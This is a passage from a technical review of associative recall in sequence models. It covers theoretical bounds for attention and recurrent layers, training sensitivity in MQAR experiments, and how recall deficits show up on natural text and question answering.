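This exactness requires a large state, whose two halves together hold $2V^2$ numbers for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. With the 8,192 tokens that Simran Arora and colleagues use, that is about 134 million numbers, however short the list of pairs.

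The one-layer model computes something very close to induction. Written as a sum over earlier positions $\tau$, its output is

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau} (x_{\tau-1}^\top x_t)\, x_\tau .$$

Position $\tau$ contributes its own token if the token before it matches the query. The second layer of an induction circuit uses the same matching rule, apart from the softmax. A two-layer Transformer stores the joined record of C and 3 at position 4, between its layers, and searches all positions once the query arrives. The recurrent layer joins C to 3 internally and adds the pair to a table in its state before the query appears. Examining only the activations between layers would therefore reveal an intermediate record in the first model but not in the second.

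### Other places to make the join

Li and colleagues combine parts of both constructions. They put a convolution in front of ordinary softmax attention and set it to delay the key vectors by one step. At position 4 the key vector then represents C and the value vector represents 3, so a single attention layer can answer the query. The layer joins each key to its value internally, as the simplified Mamba does, but it still searches a growing cache.

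Li and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which covers all good solutions of one type instead of a single solution. In this version, the convolution shifts the value vectors so that each position supplies the token after it. On A 2 C 3 C, attention divides its weight equally between the two Cs. The earlier C supplies 3 at half strength and the final C supplies nothing, because no token follows it, so doubling the output restores 3 to full strength. They prove that any model of this form that solves AR accurately enough at one length must have nearly the same filter and the same division of attention, so it also works at other lengths.

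For models of this form, then, a nearly perfect score does identify the algorithm. The proof assumes a single layer, a filter with no negative weights, and a very small error on every string. That error must be smaller for longer strings. The proof doesn't cover deeper models or a score averaged over random strings.

SSMs with fixed weights can also solve AR, even though their long convolutions can't select tokens by content. Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), in *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, prove that two such layers suffice if feedforward networks process each position before and after the second layer. Together, the layers and networks can approximate attention, returning the value vector whose key vector has the largest dot product with the query vector. The number of parameters grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary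 size, whereas an earlier bound for a Hyena-based model grew roughly as the square root of the vocabulary size.

The parameter count in this theorem does not measure memory. The convolutions in the proof have a window of $2K$ tokens for $K$ pairs, so they need access to the whole list.

### Why attention alone needs a second layer

Without a convolution, a single attention layer cannot join a key to its value before the lookup. The key vector at position 4 depends only on the token there, 3, and the position number, neither of which indicates that the previous token was C. As with linear attention, looking up C would therefore return C instead of 3.

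Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that no encoding of tokens and positions lets a one-layer transformer solve this task unless the layer is large. Their proof turns the model into a way of sending a message between two people. Alice has $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and must name Alice's bit at that place after receiving one message from her. Her message needs at least $k$ bits, because with fewer, two different bit strings would have to share a message, and Bob would get the bit wrong for one of them wherever they differ.

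Suppose Alice has 1 0 1 1 and Bob wants the third bit. Together they can write a string in which Bob's symbols alternate with Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the third bit and a 0 before each of the others, and the string ends with a second question mark:

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The token after the first question mark is Alice's third bit, so any model that solves the task will output what Bob needs.

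An attention head's output at the last position is one sum divided by another, and each sum has one term per position. The terms for Alice's positions depend only on her bits and on the final question mark, which she knows is there. She can therefore add up her own terms and send Bob two things: a weighted average of her value vectors and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds his terms and completes the calculation. For $h$ heads of width $m$ with $p$ bits of precision, Alice's message has at most $C \cdot hmp$ bits, where $C$ is a constant. Since the message must have at least $k$ bits,

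$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C},$$

where $n = 2k+1$ is the length of the string. A one-layer model must therefore grow in proportion to the string. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay constant, and the precision needs only about $\log n$ bits.

Sanford and colleagues' theorem is broad in that it allows the query, key and value vectors to be any functions of a single token and its position, and any function to turn the result into an answer. It also doesn't depend on the repeated 0s in their string, because Alice's terms would stay the same if Bob put a different key before each bit, as in AR.

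The theorem also limits only the layer's size and doesn't rule out one layer altogether. A sufficiently wide layer could store the entire string in its output vector and leave the search to the function that produces the answer. With one head of width 64 and 16-bit numbers, Alice's message could have roughly 4,000 bits, so the proof rules out a one-layer solution of that size only for strings longer than about 8,000 tokens. Most AR experiments use far shorter strings. When a one-layer attention model fails on them, as Boesch and Wee's did, the missing join is a likely reason, but the theorem alone doesn't prove that failure was inevitable.

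The result also does not apply to a layer with a convolution in front. Each of Alice's key or value vectors would depend partly on Bob's neighbouring symbol, so she could not add up her terms alone. The one-layer solution of Li and colleagues is therefore consistent with the theorem.

### Counting the bits

A second limit concerns memory and applies to any model that must answer from a fixed-size state. Suppose such a model reads $K$ pairs, and each value can be any of $V$ tokens. For a given set of keys there are $V^K$ possible lists of values. If two of these lists left the model in the same state, it would give the same answers for both, and at least one answer would be wrong for a key on which they differ. The state therefore needs at least $V^K$ distinct settings, which gives the minimum quoted earlier for storing a list of values:

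$$K \log_2 V \text{ bits}.$$

With 16 pairs and 512 possible values, the minimum is 16 × 9 = 144 bits. Allowing some errors lowers this only a little. Koren and colleagues prove that a recurrent model with a success probability of $1 - \delta$ still needs at least $(1-\delta)K\log_2 V - 1$ bits, which is about 129 bits at 90% success. They assume nothing about how the model updates its state, so the bound applies to both the full and the simplified Mamba.

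The bound assumes that the model reads the pairs before it knows the query and can't go back to them. If the query came first, the model could ignore all the pairs except the matching one and store only that pair's value, which takes $\log_2 V$ bits.

Extra computation does not remove the limit. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, counts bits in a similar way for models that run the same block of layers repeatedly. If such a model carries $s$ vectors of width $d$ at $p$ bits per number from one pass to the next, it carries $sdp$ bits each time, no matter how many passes it makes. These models can reread their input on each pass, so the bound for AR doesn't apply to them directly.

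Attention meets the same requirement by letting its memory grow. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of model on copying, where a model reads a string and must then reproduce it. A model with a fixed-size state can produce only one continuation from each state, so it can copy at most as many different strings as it has states. For random strings of 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, it needs a state of about 1,410 bits to copy them all, and with two bits fewer it would fail on more than half of them.

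Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that extends induction. Its first layer combines each run of $n$ tokens into a single code. Its second layer finds where the latest run occurred in the original string and outputs the token that came next. The method can fail only if a run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the string. For random strings of length $L$ from an alphabet of $A$ letters, the probability of a repeat is below $L^2/A^n$. For a string of 300 letters from a 26-letter alphabet and runs of five, the probability of failure is below 0.8%, and each further token in the run divides the bound by 26. The required width therefore grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

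The cache takes additional memory, which grows in proportion to the length. Jelassi and colleagues point out that this is close to the minimum for copying, since any model has to keep the whole string in some form. The Transformer's advantage in these theorems is that a small set of weights can use a memory that grows with the input, though storing the string still takes at least as much space as its bit count requires.

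The bound is also of little use for short strings. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A recurrent model that fails on a few hundred tokens may have enough bits but not have learned how to use them.

### Random projection and the recall law

Koren and colleagues work out how much state their simplified Mamba needs, which the minimum number of bits does not show. They replace the one-hot vector for each value with a shorter code of $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the embedding size, and the one for each key with a code of $N$ numbers, where $N$ is their measure of state size. This shrinks the useful half of the state from $V \times V$ to $D \times N$.

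The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections, explains why this can work. It guarantees that $V$ one-hot vectors can be mapped to vectors of roughly $(\log V)/\varepsilon^2$ numbers, with a dot product of at most about $\varepsilon$ between any two. A small number of dimensions can therefore hold a very large vocabulary with only slight overlap between the vectors. Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, which turns each key into a short code and uses the code to find the value. An ordinary hash table usually gives similar keys unrelated codes, whereas these projections preserve similarity.

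The cost is noise. Suppose the model has stored $F$ pairs and the query is C. When the model scores a wrong answer, each unrelated pair contributes the overlap between two key codes, about $1/\sqrt{N}$, times the overlap between two value codes, about $1/\sqrt{D}$. These contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so their total is about $\sqrt{F/(ND)}$. The pair for C adds noise of its own. Its key matches fully, which leaves only the overlap of about $1/\sqrt{D}$ between its value and the wrong answer. Adding the variances gives

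$$\sigma^2 = \frac{F}{ND} + \frac{1}{D} = \frac{F+N}{ND}.$$

The right answer scores about 1, with similar noise. To win, it must beat the largest of nearly $V$ wrong scores, which is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log V}$, using the natural logarithm. The probability of success is therefore approximately

$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{aF+N}} - \sqrt{2\log V}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $V$ is the whole vocabulary, half keys and half values. The constant $a$ is 1 for AR and about 5/4 for MQAR.

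When $V = 1024$, $F = 16$ and $N = 16$, the second term is $\sqrt{2 \times 6.93} = 3.72$. With $D = 32$ and $a = 1$, the first term is $\sqrt{512/32} = 4$, so the predicted accuracy is $\Phi(0.28)$, or 0.61. Doubling $D$ to 64 raises the first term to 5.66 and the predicted accuracy to 0.97.

| Embedding size $D$ | AR ($a = 1$) | MQAR ($a = 5/4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
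| 64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 128 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The number of pairs matters much more than vocabulary size. With $D = 64$ on AR, doubling the pairs to 32 lowers the predicted accuracy from 0.97 to 0.81, while doubling the vocabulary to 2,048 lowers it only to 0.96. For high accuracy, $ND$ must grow roughly in proportion to $F \log V$. The bit count grows the same way, so no other fixed-state design can improve on this rate.

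A design could still use far fewer bits. With $D = 64$ and $N = 16$, the useful half of the state has 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 16,384 bits, more than a hundred times the 144-bit minimum for these 16 pairs.

Guaranteeing recall on every possible list requires a much larger model than achieving it with high probability, because in the worst case all the noise terms have the same sign and don't cancel. If $D$ and $N$ are equal, Koren and colleagues' guarantee for 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens requires each to be about 2,900. The one-hot construction needs only 1,024, so at this size their guarantee doesn't show that compressed codes allow a smaller model.

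The value of $a$ depends on which entries in the state add noise. In A 2 C 3 C, the layer stored C under 2 as well as 3 under C. If all codes are random, these useless entries add as much noise as the real pairs, and $a$ is 2 for AR. A model can avoid this by making its key codes perpendicular to its value codes, which lowers $a$ to 1. In MQAR, the random filler between queries adds token pairs that look like real ones. Koren and colleagues assume a string with four times as many tokens as there are pairs. About a quarter of the adjacent token pairs in its second half are a key followed by a value, which gives $a \approx 5/4$ on average.

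Several other assumptions limit the law:

- **Noise:** the derivation treats the noise as normally distributed and independent across candidate answers. It also assumes a large vocabulary, many more tokens than pairs, and values of $N$ and $D$ of similar size.
- **Architecture:** the law describes a linear layer that never forgets. For the full Mamba, with its gates and nonlinear functions, Koren and colleagues chose $a$ to fit the measurements and did not derive it.
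- **Depth:** for a model with $\Lambda$ layers, they replace $N$ with $\Lambda N$, because the layers can make separate noisy lookups and add the results. Two layers with $N = 8$ should then do as well as one with $N = 16$.
- **Training:** the law predicts what the layer can store, so Koren and colleagues compare it with the best of several training runs. A typical run may do worse.

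## Accuracy comparisons between trained models

Training from random weights may never reach the solutions that theory shows to exist, so an accuracy score reflects both the architecture and its training. Later experiments traced part of the apparent architectural limits in the first MQAR comparisons to how researchers had trained the models.

### The picture in 2023 and 2024

Simran Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models that differed in their sequence mixers. They varied the width (the number of entries in each vector) and the string length between 64 and 512, tried four learning rates for each architecture, and reported the best test accuracy. Attention solved every length at a width of 64. BaseConv, H3, Hyena and RWKV (a recurrent language model that Arora's team analysed as a convolution) exceeded 90% accuracy only when the width was at least as large as the string length.

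They attributed this to the models applying the same filters to every string. To test it, they used a program to build BaseConv a new filter for each string from the distances between matching tokens, and the width it needed then stayed nearly constant. A filter computed by comparing the string with shifted copies of itself also helped, though less.

These experiments linked the growing width to fixed filters. The paper did not include Mamba, whose update depends on the current token, and early results for Mamba appeared only in a blog post. Researchers nevertheless applied the conclusion to recurrent models in general. Okpekpe and Orvieto describe the resulting view that such models can solve MQAR only if their width roughly equals the string length. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues reported that Transformers also outperform state space models at copying.

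### A narrow range of learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspected that poorly chosen learning rates had lowered the scores of recurrent models. To test this, they trained more than 3,000 models, using about 20,000 hours of GPU time. They first ran the original code with the original learning rates, then repeated the comparison with a finer grid of learning rates.

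Attention scored well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena stayed near zero at most rates and jumped to nearly perfect accuracy within a narrow window. Four rates evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 0.01 are each about 4.6 times the one before, so all four can miss a narrower window, and reporting the best result then doesn't help. With a finer grid, two-layer Mamba models solved MQAR on strings much longer than their width. The other recurrent models generally improved too, but Hyena still trailed attention by a wide margin at small widths.

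Boesch and Wee measured the same sensitivity at a smaller scale, with 32 pairs and a state of 1,024 numbers. They compared the official Mamba-2 code with a gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a forget gate, and gave both a short convolution. The table shows the mean accuracy of five runs at each learning rate.

| Learning rate | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.967 |
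| 0.003 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.330 |

A study that used only the first rate would report a 10-point gap, more than twice the gap between the two models at their best. A study that used only the last rate would reverse the ranking, because two of the five Mamba-2 runs and four of the five DeltaNet runs collapsed at that rate. The code also affects accuracy. A simplified Mamba-2 that Boesch and Wee wrote for older hardware averaged 0.592 with the same state size.

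Okpekpe and Orvieto hypothesize that forget gates make the learning-rate window narrow. In Mamba, a token's contribution to a later output shrinks by a forget factor at every step in between. The gradient, which training uses to update the weights, shrinks by the same product. If the factor is 0.95, only 0.6% of the signal remains after 100 tokens. DeltaNet has no forget gate, and in one-layer tests at widths up to 256 it was about as robust to changes in learning rate as attention. Mamba-2, which still has a forget gate, was only slightly more stable than Mamba. Learning speed also fits this explanation. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained six kinds of linear attention on MQAR, plain linear attention and DeltaNet did best, and the versions with forget gates approached similar scores more slowly.

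### Width against depth

Okpekpe and Orvieto tuned the learning rates and compared one-layer and two-layer models at six widths from 64 to 2,048. Each layer consisted of a sequence mixer and a small feedforward network.

Two-layer attention solved even the hardest setting at the smallest width. One-layer attention failed in every setting, and making it wider had no effect. Recurrent models always improved with width and could succeed with a single layer. On strings of 256 tokens with 16 pairs, the smallest width at which a one-layer model solved the task was 64 for Mamba and 1,024 for Hyena. The 2023 finding therefore still holds for Hyena, whose filters are fixed and whose width had to exceed the string length, but not for Mamba.

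Extra position information didn't close the gap between the recurrent models. Mamba stayed at 99% and Hyena at around 30% with each of the three kinds of position encoding tested.

In every setting, one-layer attention got about one pair right per string on average, which is also what guessing at random among the listed values would get. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that the model may lack the memory for more pairs, but the score gives no evidence that it stored even one. The model's failure on the rebinding control is consistent with this.

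The strings here had at most 512 tokens, far too few for the theorem of Sanford and colleagues to explain the failure. A likelier cause is that nothing joins each key to its value, since the same layer succeeds when a short convolution joins them.

Copying produced the same contrast between width and depth. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained large models to reproduce a string after reading it:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
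|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

An experimenter can match the Transformer's 150 million parameters by doubling Mamba's depth from 12 to 24 layers or by widening it by 38%, but Mamba appears able to copy only when it is widened. Total memory can't explain the difference. Each layer's state grows in proportion to its width, so if other settings are equal, the 24-layer model has about 45% more total state than the wide 12-layer one. Either a layer can't easily use what other layers have stored, or the deeper model is harder to train.

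Whether researchers see a difference between models also depends on the width at which they compare them. Boesch and Wee found large gaps between recurrent architectures at a width of 32, but at 128 every one of them solved every MQAR setting. In *Memory by Design*, Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained several newer recurrent models on strings of up to 256 tokens and tested them on strings of 1,024. Their own model, the Bayesian Layer, had similarly high recall to MesaNet and RWKV-7 at a width of 256, but higher recall than both at 128. The Bayesian Layer keeps a second matrix that records how certain each part of its memory is, and the advantage of this showed only when space was short.

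Attention isn't perfect at every size either. *DART* tests models with widths as small as 32 on strings as long as 1,024 tokens, and its attention baseline was unreliable when the model was narrow and the string long. The earlier result that attention always solves MQAR came from experiments with widths of 64 or more and strings of at most 512 tokens.

### A drop in loss without a gain in accuracy

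Okpekpe and Orvieto also tracked the one-layer models during training on strings with 16 pairs. Hyena's accuracy rose smoothly as its loss fell. Attention's loss stayed level for a while, dropped suddenly and levelled off again, but its accuracy barely changed. Mamba's loss had a similar sudden drop, but Mamba went on to solve the task.

Researchers associate this kind of sudden drop with the formation of induction heads in Transformers with two or more layers. Okpekpe and Orvieto hypothesize that one-layer attention begins to form an induction head but can't use it without another layer.

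The drop in loss could have a simpler explanation. Suppose that before the drop the model spreads its guesses evenly over all 8,192 tokens. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, is then $\ln 8192 \approx 9.0$. If it learns to guess evenly among only the 16 values in the string, the loss falls to $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$, while accuracy reaches only 1/16, or about 6%. A single attention layer can do this by giving all the values equal weight, without matching any key, so this large drop would involve no part of an induction head. The loss curve alone can't separate the two explanations. That would require examining what the attention head does before and after the drop.

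### How many pairs a state can hold

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity directly by training models on more pairs than the models could recall. They used 4,096 possible keys, 4,096 possible values, and strings six times as long as the number of pairs. Their basic model had a width of 64 and four heads, each with a 16 × 16 state, for a total of 1,024 entries. As they added pairs, the number of pairs the model retrieved approached 32.

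They repeated the test with states of 256 and 4,096 entries. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet still retrieved close to $S/32$ pairs, where $S$ is the number of entries. This is a count of correct answers, not a limit up to which a model recalls every pair. In one experiment they gave every model $S/16$ pairs, and a typical model got about half of them right.

That experiment tested whether parameters matter separately from memory. It held the state size fixed and varied the width of linear-attention models from 32 to 512, the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, and the number of heads from 1 to 16. Most models stayed near $S/32$. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some models with few heads whose key and value vectors differed in length.

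This helps explain why width usually matters so much. If a model has four heads and square states, a width of $d$ gives a state of $4 \times (d/4)^2 = d^2/4$ entries and a capacity of about $d^2/128$ pairs. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the capacity. Most of this increase comes from the larger state, and little from the extra parameters.

The capacity can also be expressed in bits. At 12 bits per value, 32 pairs take 384 bits. Spread over 1,024 entries, that is

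$$\frac{32 \times 12}{1024} = 0.375 \text{ bits per entry}.$$

A 16-bit number could in principle carry 16 bits, so by the bit-counting bound these states could hold about 43 times as much information. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a capacity of $S/36$ pairs. If half of those tokens are again values, each value takes 14 bits, which gives 0.389 bits per state entry. The models recalled fewer pairs with the larger vocabulary but stored nearly the same amount of information. This roughly matches Koren and colleagues' theory, which predicts that the required state grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary. That logarithm rises by 15% here, and the measured state per pair rose by 12.5%.

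Lindqvist and Orvieto then used $S/36$ to predict how many pairs a much larger layer could retrieve. Each layer of their language models has 131,072 state entries, so it should retrieve about 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers of that state size, gradually increasing the number of pairs to 4,096 in a context of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs (84%), and linear attention retrieved 3,018 (74%). DeltaNet's result was within about 5% of the prediction, which was extrapolated from models with at most one thirty-second of the state size. A layer in those language models has a width of 1,024, about one sixteenth of what it would need if recurrent models required a width equal to the string length.

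A large state is useful only if the model learns to retain information in it. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested single layers with identical state sizes on reading 4,096 random tokens and then reproducing them. They supplied the correct preceding token at each step, so a mistake could not affect later predictions. The layers' forget gates used either one factor per head or a separate factor for each entry of the key vector.

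| Update rule | Forget gate | Copied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | none | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | one factor per head | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention | one factor per head | 83.7% |
| Gated linear attention | one factor per key entry | 66.8% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one factor per key entry | 48.5% |

The last two models could have learned to keep every factor close to 1, as the models with one factor per head did. Instead, 31% of the key entries in one and 44% in the other lost more than half of their stored content at every token, so training had in effect switched off part of the memory. Models with the same nominal memory can therefore score very differently for reasons unrelated to capacity. The gate analysis covers one trained model of each kind, so the exact percentages could differ in another run.

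### The distance curriculum

Boesch and Wee's haystack task, which places distractors between four pairs and a single query, is the clearest case of a failure that only appeared to be architectural. Under ordinary training, three kinds of recurrent model stayed at chance in all 45 runs, scoring between 0.014 and 0.023, while two-layer attention scored perfectly in all 15.

The scores were equally poor at 64, 128 and 256 tokens, so the models had apparently never learned to store the pairs. Gradual forgetting would have caused lower scores on longer strings. Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to store them to the training signal. With one graded answer at the end of each string, the model gets very little information about which earlier tokens it should have kept.

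They then changed the training but kept the architecture. In each batch, they drew the distance between the pairs and the query at random, from zero to the maximum, so that the model also saw easy cases with the query soon after the list. They always tested at the maximum distance. Accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000. The model was a gated DeltaNet with a short convolution that read the string in both directions. A version that read only from left to right also succeeded in half of its runs when trained with this curriculum and four graded queries per string.

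The curriculum doesn't always work. Runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, tend to end with accuracy either near chance or near perfect. Boesch and Wee therefore report how many runs succeed, counting a run as a success if it scores above 0.8 in the 64-token tests. The 256-token tests were longer and also used the harder collision-key version of the task.

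| Tokens | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Maximum distance only, four graded queries | 1 of 10 |
| 64 | Random distances, one graded query | 7 of 10 |
| 64 | Random distances, four graded queries | 6 of 10 |
| 256 | Random distances over the full range | 0 of 9 |
| 256 | Distances that grow on a fixed schedule | 4 of 5 |
| 512 | Distances that grow on a fixed schedule | 0 of 6 |
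| 512 | Distances that grow only while accuracy holds | 6 of 6 |

Grading more answers made no measurable difference, so the improvement came from varying the distances. The nine failures at 256 tokens come from runs with several widths, training lengths and learning rates, so that comparison is less controlled than the others. At 512 tokens, the fixed schedule increased the distances regardless of the model's accuracy. In the last row, the distances increased only while a running estimate of accuracy stayed above 0.6, and all six runs ended with accuracy between 0.825 and 0.993. Without that last row, there would have been good reason to think that 512 tokens was too long for this architecture.

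Differences between seeds can also look like differences between models. With 32 pairs and no convolution, the first three runs of DeltaNet averaged 0.769 and the first three of gated DeltaNet averaged 0.446, which suggested that the forget gate was harmful. After 20 runs of each, the averages were 0.561 and 0.518, a difference well within chance. Individual runs of plain DeltaNet ranged from 0.09 to 0.93. Many MQAR comparisons, including those by Okpekpe and Orvieto and by Dowling and colleagues, use three seeds per setting.

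### What success and failure can show

If one trained model recalls every pair, its architecture can do the task at that size, even if nine other training runs fail. This result applies only to strings like those in the test, and it does not show how the model finds the answer.

A failed run shows only that this training did not find weights that solve the task. Two versions of the model in *DART* illustrate this. Both add to Mamba-2 an attention step that searches stored summaries of earlier parts of the string. One version uses the same learned vector to read from the recurrent state and from the summaries, and it scored at least 95.9% at every width and length tested. The other learned a separate vector for the summaries and scored 0.00% in all nine settings. As the paper defines them, copying the weights for the recurrent-state vector into those for the summary vector would turn the failing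 version into the successful one, so the failing version can represent every solution available to the other.

Each additional failed run adds only a little evidence that an architecture can't do the task. If an architecture succeeds in one run out of ten, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. Six failures out of six are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%. A low success rate is a disadvantage for someone choosing an architecture, because every failed run uses computing time, but it doesn't mean the architecture is unable to do the task.

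Proving that a model can't recall a given number of pairs requires an argument that covers all possible weights, such as the bit-counting bound. A state of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has 16,384 bits, enough for at most 1,365 values of 12 bits. No training method could make a model with that state recall 1,400 pairs with 12-bit values perfectly. If the same model fails on 64 pairs, the bound doesn't explain the failure, which could be due to the learning rate, the seed, the order of the training examples or the update rule.

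## Whether scores carry over to natural text

Because a program generates the strings in these experiments, the experimenter knows which tokens require a lookup. Such tokens aren't marked in ordinary text, so researchers needed a way to identify the words a model could predict by recall before they could test whether MQAR scores carry over to language models.

### AR-hits and the gap of 2023

Simran Arora and colleagues looked for pairs of adjacent tokens that repeat within the same context. The second token of a repeated pair is an AR-hit if the pair occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. In an example from Eyuboglu and colleagues, when a passage repeats the name "Maison Bergey", the second "Bergey" is an AR-hit. The "Obama" in a repeated "Barack Obama" is not, because the pair is common enough for a model to have memorised it.

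This rule is a proxy for recall. A model might predict a repeated word from the topic without looking anything up, and the rule misses any recall that goes through a synonym or a paraphrase. But a program can apply it to millions of tokens. The rule marked 6.4% of the tokens in the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

Simran Arora and colleagues then trained language models with different sequence mixers on 10 billion tokens of the Pile and measured their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table gives the results for models with about 360 million parameters. The "long convolution" model lacks the multiplicative gates that the others have.

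| Model | All tokens | AR-hits | Other tokens | Reported share of the gap due to AR-hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 | – |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 | 100% |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 | 98.2% |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 | 65.8% |
| Long convolution | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 | 40.5% |

RWKV and Hyena were nearly as good as attention on ordinary tokens and about twice as perplexed on AR-hits. The last column comes from the formula

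$$\frac{\text{fraction of tokens that are AR-hits} \times \text{loss gap on AR-hits}}{\text{loss gap on all tokens}}.$$

Simran Arora and colleagues reported an average share of 82% for the gated-convolution models. The individual shares are less reliable than the perplexities used to calculate them. For H3, the rounded figures give 0.064 × 0.89 / 0.095, or about 60%, which is near the published value. For Hyena, they give about 65%, well below the published 98.2%.

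A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on AR-hits than an attention model with 70 million, even though it was trained on five times as much text. Its perplexity was 3.43, compared with 2.41 for the attention model.

A further experiment gave more evidence linking the gap to lookups. Simran Arora and colleagues added attention to three layers of a BaseConv model, but only at positions whose token had occurred earlier in the text. Perplexity on AR-hits fell from 5.98 to 2.35, and overall perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to that of the attention model. When they put the attention at random positions instead, perplexity was no better on AR-hits (6.17) and worse overall (12.94).

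Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared two public models with 7 billion parameters, RWKV-Raven and Llama 2. They didn't have the training data to tell which pairs were rare, so they inserted 16 to 256 random pairs of tokens into sequences of 1,024 tokens. RWKV's predictions of the repeated values got worse as the number of pairs grew, while Llama 2's did not. The two models had different training data, so the sequence mixer may not be the only cause of the difference.

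### The same measurement in 2026

H3, Hyena and the 2023 version of RWKV are no longer the main alternatives to attention. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the measurement with four newer recurrent designs: DeltaNet, gated linear attention (GLA), Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). They trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and kept the rest of each layer the same.

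Only 1.7% of the tokens in their test sample were AR-hits. The difference from 6.4% comes partly from the tokenizer but more from the text. With the 2023 study's tokenizer, the rate on FineWeb-Edu rises to 2.4%, and the rate on a public subset of the Pile is 4.3%. That subset omits several sources, including books and film subtitles, that made up about a quarter of the original.

The next table gives the attention model's loss in nats (units of the natural logarithm) and how much higher or lower each recurrent model's loss was.

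| Model | All tokens except AR-hits | All AR-hits | AR-hits 512 or more tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (loss) | 2.39 | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| DeltaNet (difference) | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.46 |
| GLA (difference) | +0.02 | +0.22 | +0.56 |
| Gated DeltaNet (difference) | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.39 |
| KDA (difference) | −0.02 | +0.12 | +0.33 |

All four recurrent models have a deficit of 0.12 to 0.22 nats on AR-hits and almost none elsewhere, so the 2023 pattern holds for newer designs. The 82% figure does not hold, because by the 2023 formula AR-hits account for only about 7% of DeltaNet's overall gap, 16% of GLA's and 20% of Gated DeltaNet's. KDA has no overall gap, since its average loss is lower than attention's.

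AR-hits are rarer in this text, and the models' deficit on each one is also smaller. In 2023, the deficit for Hyena and RWKV was about 0.66 nats at a similar model size. The text is different too, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the architectures.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then asked what makes a repeated word hard for the recurrent models. They looked at the second mention of rare single tokens and split the cases by whether the token just before it, the cue, was the same as at the first mention. If a text introduces "Maison Bergey", a later "Maison Bergey" repeats the cue, while "old Bergey" does not.

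When the first mention was at least 512 tokens back, the recurrent models' losses exceeded attention's by 0.02 to 0.20 nats if the preceding token was new and by 0.52 to 0.85 nats if it matched. With a match, a recurrent model typically assigned the correct token 43% to 59% of the probability that attention did. All the models did better with a match, but attention improved far more.

This is good evidence that AR tests something relevant to text. The deficit is largest where a model can find an earlier copy of the current token and return the token that followed it, the same lookup MQAR requires. We can't infer from the losses how either kind of model performs this lookup.

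### When the question hides the difference

Benchmarks for question answering can miss this deficit. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested attention and KDA on TriviaQA, where the model reads a document and then completes a statement about it. For example, it has to complete a statement about which singer played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth*. They also tried a prefix prompt, made up of the four words just before the answer in the document, which in this example were "Goblin King (played by".

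A model might know about David Bowie from training, so they also replaced every mention of each answer in the documents with random words of similar length, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie". They then counted how often the output contained the replacement. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,190 examples.

| Document | Prompt | Attention | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Original question | 44.0 | 42.7 |
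| Unedited | Preceding four words | 83.6 | 69.8 |
| Answer replaced | Original question | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| Answer replaced | Preceding four words | 73.8 | 60.3 |

On the edited documents, the two models score 2 points apart with the original question and 13.5 points apart with the four preceding words. The 2-point difference could be due to chance in the choice of examples. The four words alone do not reveal the answer, since neither model scored above 7.2% on any dataset when it saw them without the document.

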